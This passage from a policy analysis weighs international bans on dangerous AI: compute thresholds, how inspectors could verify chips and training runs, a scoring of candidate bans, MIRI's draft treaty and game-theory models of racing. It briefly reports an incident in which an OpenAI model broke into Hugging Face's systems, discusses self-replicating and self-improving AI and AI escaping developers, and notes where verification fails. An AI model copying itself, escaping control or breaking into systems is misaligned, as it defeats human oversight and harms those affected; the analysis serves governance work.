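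Lower thresholds also reach smaller companies. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, objected that a 10^25 threshold would impose costs on them and give the richest laboratories an advantage (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). He compared it with the roughly 10^27 operations that people associate with leading models. Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, since most of its 2026 models fell well short of 10^27. His objection about costs still holds, and it gets stronger each time a government lowers the threshold to keep up.

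The rate of decline may not be fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the estimated efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 to a new type of model, the transformer, and to a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. Both help far less in small training runs. If that is generally true, a cap on computing would also slow the progress that makes the cap obsolete. The evidence stops in 2023, though, and much of the recent progress comes from a later stage of training.

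That later stage also makes pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, an unreliable measure of capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories set common limits based partly on this loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is useful for research but does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could create new risks. Anthropic prefers to combine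 several measures, including tests of finished models and the share of research that AI performs.

### What inspectors could observe

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart write that banning dangerous AI directly would be ideal but is "currently intractable" because nobody understands the dangers well enough. They propose checking for large training runs instead. Most research on verification takes a similar approach, since hardware is easier to find than a capability. The table shows what each kind of check could reveal.

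| Object of the check | What outsiders could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | How many the few factories make, and where they go | Chips diverted on the way |
| Data centres | Where the large ones are | Small or disguised sites |
| Training runs | Their size, at sites with monitoring | Runs elsewhere, and the abilities a run will produce |
| Models on a company's own servers | Test scores, if the company gives access | Abilities the tests don't bring out, and undisclosed models |
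| Downloadable weights | That somebody has published them | Who has copies, and how users have changed them |

Chips are the best starting point because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at these companies could count new chips and follow them to registered data centres.

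Finding the chips already sold is harder. Epoch AI, a research group, counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's public survey of the largest data centres covered sites with only 15 per cent of the chips, though it did not look for small sites.

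Satellites can help detect large data centres, which need conspicuous cooling equipment. Detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips use. Smaller sites can do more as training takes less computation. The training times in the table below assume that each H100 performs 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its top speed.

| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | How it looks from outside | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 3 x 10^24 |
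|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very hard to conceal | 29 days | Under a day |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant on a small building | 9½ months | 9 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like a hotel's or a hospital's | 8 years | 3 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a shipping container | 79 years | 2½ years |

A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could not finish a training run of 10^26 operations in any useful time. But if the ability that run would produce needs only 3 x 10^24 operations two years later, the site could produce it in about three months. These times are minimums, because real projects also need experiments and skilled staff. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four treaty proposals, of which the strictest would ban training above 10^24 operations and the two loosest only above 10^27. A limit of 10^27 would have allowed nearly all of Anthropic's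 2026 models, and a hidden site could soon break a limit of 10^24 undetected.

Inside a registered data centre, inspectors would need to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one for customers. The draft treaty in Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would do this partly by slowing the connections between chips. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions involves much less communication between them. Inspectors could also measure power use and network traffic from outside the chips, which is one of the layers of verification in Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They could rerun part of a declared job to check that the company described it honestly. None of these measures would show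 what the new model can do.

Auditors could instead check how a company divides its computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job and publish the totals. In their example, a slowdown cuts research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing. They concede that the basic method is not robust against cheating, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If this means 6 per cent of the company's total computing, the error for a company with a million H100s would still equal 60,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about seven weeks.

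Inspecting models requires people inside the laboratories. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to that of its own risk staff. Such access would reveal more than satellites could, but it depends on the company's consent, and governments may not want foreign evaluators at their leading laboratories.

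A ban on a capability is hardest to enforce when anyone can download the weights of a model that has it. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B, a downloadable model that runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded 33 per cent of the time, the same rate as GPT-5.4. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates that downloadable models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can show that every copy has been deleted, whereas a government can show that it has destroyed its landmines.

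### Is verification good enough?

The argument that a ban could be checked relies on how concentrated the hardware is. A few companies make the chips, and the largest data centres are visible from space. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, add that inspectors can have the power cut to registered chips if they can't tell what the chips are doing. Governments would also use their intelligence agencies, which can recruit informants and intercept communications. Scharre and Lamberth argue that states don't need a formal verification system if they can see enough of what others do. They can see this most easily for very large training runs.

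Sceptics can answer that even a perfect count of chips would not show whether an existing model can copy itself. Koopmanschap and Barten also admit that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Their study does not cover commercial and legal obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other, or what would happen after inspectors found a violation. The figure of 10,000 chips for reliable detection comes from a single analysis.

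Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 strengthened the sceptics' position. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called it bad news for agreements that rely on checking computing, because unmonitored groups might already have enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered only "most" of the year's models, and that the strongest ones probably used more than 10^26 operations. They disagree mainly about how much computing the most dangerous abilities need, and nobody outside the companies has the figures to settle it.

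A register of new chips would not cover those that owners have already hidden, so each year without one adds to the stock that inspectors would have to find. The hidden chips also become more useful as training gets cheaper. A check on very large training runs could probably work if governments began it soon. It would give them a few years of warning about new models, but it would not detect the abilities of models that people have already downloaded.

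## Which AI bans could be negotiated, and in what legal form?

Governments weigh more than verification before they accept a ban, and the protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections. Five questions, drawn from that case and from Scharre and Lamberth's measures of desirability and feasibility, give a rough scale of how easy an AI ban would be to negotiate. Each answer is worth up to two points, and a higher total means an easier ban.

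| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would the major powers give up? | Something they are investing in heavily | Something useful | Little that they want |
| How sharply can a text describe it? | Only as a matter of degree | By a threshold that experts must keep current | As a plain act or device |
| Can the text exempt lawful uses? | Hardly, because they need the same skills | Partly, with safeguards | Yes, in a sentence |
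| Would others see a breach? | Only through luck or spying | Sometimes | Usually |
| How many states must join? | Most of the world | About ten | Two or three |

### Six candidates on one scale

The grades below are judgements, and another reader of the same evidence could put most of them a point higher or lower. The first row is the laser ban, graded on the facts as they stood in October 1995.

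| Candidate | Give up | Describe | Exempt | See | States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| AI control of nuclear launch | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| AI help with biological weapons | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Weapons that target people autonomously | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Development of superintelligence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Self-copying systems | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
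| AI that improves itself without human direction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The United States and China accepted the principle behind a ban on AI nuclear launch in 2024. China's account of the September 2026 summit between Xi and Trump extended it to AI in general, which "must be kept under human control" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). A treaty could easily exempt early-warning software. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but none of them would let outsiders inspect its launch procedures. The score of two points for sacrifice may be too high. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule, because automatic launch might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground.

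Nearly every government has already renounced biological weapons, so governments would give up little by banning companies and others from offering AI systems that substantially help untrained people make such weapons. The ban would need a threshold for "substantial" help, probably based on tests with novices. Vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge. A company can give them vetted accounts on its own servers, but nobody can vet the users of a model whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can test models on the market, but not those a state keeps secret.

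The score is low mainly because armies want weapons that choose people as targets. A drone that can finish its attack after losing its radio link is valuable in Ukraine whether it is chasing a tank or a soldier, and dozens of armies can buy the parts. An exemption for missile defences and radar-hunting weapons would be simple to write because they do not aim at people, but it would be harder to say whether a weapon that attacks a truck with a driver in it is aiming at a person. Investigators could take apart a captured drone to learn whether it can attack by itself, but that would not show whether it had done so.

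Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every kind of mental work. The central disagreement is whether governments would give up much by banning its development. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If the major powers believed this, the first grade would rise from 0 to 2. But they mostly see superintelligence as an advantage worth pursuing. According to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026), Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up.

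Some legislators want to act anyway. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, unveiled on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). More than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the prime minister to support a similar bill by Alex Sobel, but the government called a ban the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

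Nobody wants an uncontrolled AI system that copies itself, but the ability to self-copy comes with skills that customers pay for, so lawful uses are hard to exempt. The ability can be defined strictly. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) counts only copies that a system makes of itself without human help. Downloadable models already have some of this ability, so a ban would need almost every country to take part.

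A ban on AI that improves itself would be no easier to negotiate, even though only two states host most of the leading developers. Companies already use AI for much of their research, and a treaty phrase like "without human direction" could describe anything from a model that nobody supervises to one whose supervisor approves a hundred experiments a day. A treaty could allow supervised work, but outsiders would have little chance of knowing how much supervision took place.

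The totals give all five questions equal weight, which is arbitrary. The first question probably deserves more, because a major power that wants something can usually block a ban on it. Counting it double keeps nuclear launch and biological weapons in the lead and widens the gap between them and the rest from two points to four. The ranking is awkward for campaigners, because the highest-scoring ban forbids something that no government is known to be doing with modern AI.

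### What the published drafts contain

Campaigners have concentrated on the ban that is hardest to negotiate. Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, worked on an early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban AI development above a set amount of computing. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out the agreement's fifteen articles.

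Article I forbids parties to develop superintelligence or to let anyone in their jurisdiction do so. Article II defines it as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model without authorization and above the permitted limits is trying to build superintelligence. This removes the need to prove intent, a requirement that has frustrated accusations under the Biological Weapons Convention.

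The limits themselves are numerical:

| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100 chips or the equivalent | Only in monitored facilities |
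| Research that advances towards superintelligence | Banned |

If each chip performs 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second, an unmonitored cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. The ban on research is included because better methods would otherwise make these thresholds less effective, though MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, few enough for interviews and whistleblowers to reveal a good deal. That estimate may hold for today's specialists, but it becomes less reliable as AI systems take over more of the work.

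*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its writers call it illustrative and say they are not well versed in international law.

### Seven legal forms

Each of the main designs has precedents, and each suits some candidates better than others. The last column is again a judgement.

| Form | Precedent | Candidate it suits best |
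|---|---|---|
| Closed list | CCW protocols | AI control of nuclear launch |
| General rule with an illustrative annex | Chemical Weapons Convention | AI help with biological weapons |
| Framework treaty with later protocols | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | None of the six by itself |
| Technical body that sets the limits | Chemical schedules, in part | Self-copying systems |
| Time-limited ban | Washington Naval Treaty | AI that improves itself |
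| Agreement among a few states | US–Soviet arms treaties | Superintelligence |
| Majority treaty without the leading states | Mines treaty, nuclear ban treaty | Weapons that target people |

A closed list bans only what it names, so its entries can go out of date quickly as AI changes. An entry that describes an act goes out of date more slowly than one that describes a technology. For example, a missile launch without a human decision will mean the same thing in twenty years. A short list of acts would therefore work, but it would leave out the capabilities that most worry the scientists who want red lines.

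Negotiators could instead write a general rule, such as a duty not to build AI systems that people cannot reliably control, and attach an annex of examples. Unlike the Rome Statute's annex, this one would only illustrate the rule, so the rule would apply even if states never agreed on an entry. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have an international obligation to address the threat from AI, based on human rights law and the precautionary principle (the idea that governments should act against serious dangers before they have full proof). The weakness is that each government would judge whether the companies it hosts comply, as it does with its own weapons. An annex would give critics specific examples to cite, but it would help much more if inspectors checked compliance, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

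A framework treaty sets out principles and procedures first and leaves the limits to protocols. Maas and Villalobos prefer this form because separate treaties on each AI problem could produce a "fragmented international legal regime", according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The same review describes a proposal by Cass-Beggs and others for a framework convention with nine possible protocols. Opponents object that states can join the framework, skip every protocol and claim to have acted. They can cite the Council of Europe's convention as an example. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that eight of the jurisdictions it studied had negotiated or signed that convention, and that none of them took on any duty aimed at general-purpose AI by doing so. Supporters can reply that a framework provides a standing forum in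 which a later majority could move faster, but this works only if the amendment rules let a majority act, and the CCW's do not.

Letting experts set the numerical limits would keep a ban current. In MIRI's draft, a Coalition Technical Body maintains the approved methods and coordinates verification. To meet the objection that no great power would let foreign experts set limits on a strategic technology, the draft gives the United States and China, the first members of an Executive Council, a veto over anything the technical body decides. The veto protects sovereignty, but a deadlock would loosen the ban because the limits would stay fixed while training methods improved. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold a year, the older and lower estimate that MIRI uses, a model trained at the frozen limit of 10^24 operations after two years would match one that needs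 9 x 10^24 today. A better design would lower the limits automatically each year unless both governments agreed to stop, so that a deadlock would leave the reductions in place.

A time limit makes a ban easier to accept. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, and its parties made it permanent in 1995. The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on warships ended after Japan gave notice, and the states that banned bombing from balloons in 1899 let that ban lapse. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed eight treaties or treaty regimes and found that none set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Finke therefore proposes a five-year cap on training, during which a new organization would draft the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties still disagreed after five years, they could extend the cap for two more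 years or end it. A party could leave earlier on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest construction of a leading data centre took roughly four months, so the remaining parties would have time to respond to a rival outside the agreement.

As Finke acknowledges, companies could spend five years preparing for the cap to expire. The larger problem is that an expiry date would let one party end the ban by refusing to extend it, much as the CCW's consensus rule lets one objector prevent a ban. MIRI's researchers reject a fixed term this short because solving the technical problems might take decades. Finke would reply that governments will not sign a treaty without an exit. An open-ended ban with a right to withdraw would also give them an exit, and a state that wanted to race would have to take the first step publicly.

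A bargain between the United States and China would cover most of the companies that matter, and the United States and the Soviet Union managed several such treaties during the Cold War. MIRI researchers estimate that if the two countries did not enforce the pact on others, the next country would catch up in a couple of years. They propose denying AI chips to states that stay out, and taking stronger measures if sanctions fail. Article XII of their annotated draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter to justify "pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence projects. This is the legally weakest part of the design. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it, and the Charter describes self-defence as a response to an armed attack. Claiming a right to strike other countries' data centres would also make it harder to persuade those countries to join.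 A pact without that article would be narrower and last for less time, but a couple of years would still be longer than anything governments have obtained so far.

Other states could also agree on a treaty without the United States and China. The nuclear ban treaty has 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty without those two countries could likewise fail to reach the developers. But if it included the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, and the countries that make advanced chips and memory, its members could restrict the supply of hardware to everyone else. Non-nuclear states have no similar leverage, because they do not supply the parts for other countries' warheads. The governments restricting hardware would risk a serious quarrel with Washington and Beijing, and none has offered to do so. A treaty on weapons that target people already has the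 support of 98 states, and it would not need such leverage to bind its own members' armies.

### Does a weak first text lead to a stronger one?

Lonergan classes the recent arrangements between the United States and China as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and misunderstanding between rivals. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also announced a channel for reporting incidents. Neither arrangement includes enforcement or verification. As of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China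 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Supporters of small steps see them as the start of a sequence. Researchers at MIRI want a near-total halt, but they propose beginning with confidence-building and transparency because arms control has usually grown that way. The best example for this approach is the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 imposed no binding cuts, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later.

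Others fear that a weak agreement will satisfy the public and leave the danger in place. The history of nuclear testing supports this fear. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed voters, but they kept testing underground. States did not adopt a ban on all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force. Climate policy shows a similar pattern. Finke notes that the Paris Agreement required new national plans by February 2025, but only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted one by September.

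These cases suggest that it matters which problem the first agreement solves. The 1963 test ban treaty removed the harm that voters could see and did little to slow the arms race. The Vienna Convention removed no harm, so the pressure continued, and it organized the research and meetings that the next negotiators needed. A ban on nuclear launch by machines or on chatbots that pose as people could work like the test ban, letting leaders announce a red line while companies continue the research that the scientists fear. A register of advanced chips would be more like the Vienna Convention, because it would forbid nothing but is necessary for any cap on training to work.

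The pace of AI development is another argument against starting with a weak text and strengthening it later. The CCW's parties took sixteen years to strengthen their first protocol on mines, and mines changed little in that time. Finke proposes reversing the order, so that states impose the limit first and settle the terms for lifting it later. This is sensible for a technology that changes so fast, but it requires from the start the political will that a weak first text is supposed to create.

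### Would an incident or a sudden advance make agreement easier?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which governments shut down a dangerous AI system, recognise it as a warning and agree to limit training. In it, the United States and China both want to slow down, but each fears that the other will not.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to find when such an agreement would serve each state's own interest. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and the chance that racing causes a catastrophe at 15 per cent, a figure drawn from surveys of researchers. In a simplified version, two states are equally advanced, the loser gets nothing, and a state racing against a paused rival always wins. Let C be the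 harm from a catastrophe, which both states suffer. The table gives the first state's expected result.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| **State races** | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better when 0.5 exceeds 0.85 − 0.15C, which happens when C is greater than about 2.3. A catastrophe must therefore look more than twice as bad as victory looks good. If the rival races, racing is always better here, because pausing does nothing to reduce the rival's 15 per cent risk. So when C is above 2.3, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on whether each state trusts the other to stop. If C is lower, only the mutual race is stable. In the full model, a state may be ahead or unsure of winning, and pausing can then be worthwhile even against a rival that races, if a catastrophe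 looks bad enough.

An incident could help by making leaders take the risk more seriously. If both governments initially put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, C must exceed 9 for a mutual pause to be stable. If an incident raises their estimate to 15 per cent, C need only exceed 2.3. But a race would also remain stable, so taking the risk more seriously would not be enough to stop it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and predicts that a warning could speed up the race if each side trusts itself more than its rival. In the same simplified game, suppose a state thinks that it would cause a catastrophe 5 per cent of the time and its rival 15 per cent. If the rival races, the state gains 0.475 + 0.05C by racing instead of pausing, where C is how bad it thinks the catastrophe would be. A warning that raises C therefore gives the state more reason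 to race. The paper concludes that a warning would matter only if it changed the rewards themselves, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for the harm they cause.

A sudden advance in AI would strengthen the case for a ban by making the danger more believable, but it would also give states more reason to race. Roussel and colleagues find that states race harder when they are confident that superintelligence is possible, and hardest when they are nearly level. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Rendall and colleagues add that governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so each may misjudge who is ahead, and a state that fears falling behind may act rashly in a crisis.

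Neither model was built to predict a particular negotiation, and both treat each government as a single rational actor. Events since July 2026, when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face's systems, offer a small test. The incidents have led to alarm, calls for control and an American proposal for an alert channel, while Trump has continued to argue against slowing down. This fits the prediction that warnings alone do not end a race. But none of the incidents killed anyone, and a deadly one could have a quite different effect.

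*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how warnings about misaligned AI differ from warnings about a shift in military power. The difference probably determines whether an incident moves governments toward a ban. If an AI system escaped its developers and damaged several countries, each government would see that its own projects are dangerous too. An AI-assisted attack by one state on another would instead show the victim that it needs better AI. Early accounts of a real incident may not make clear which of these has happened, so a working communication channel between Washington and Beijing could matter more in the first days than any draft treaty.
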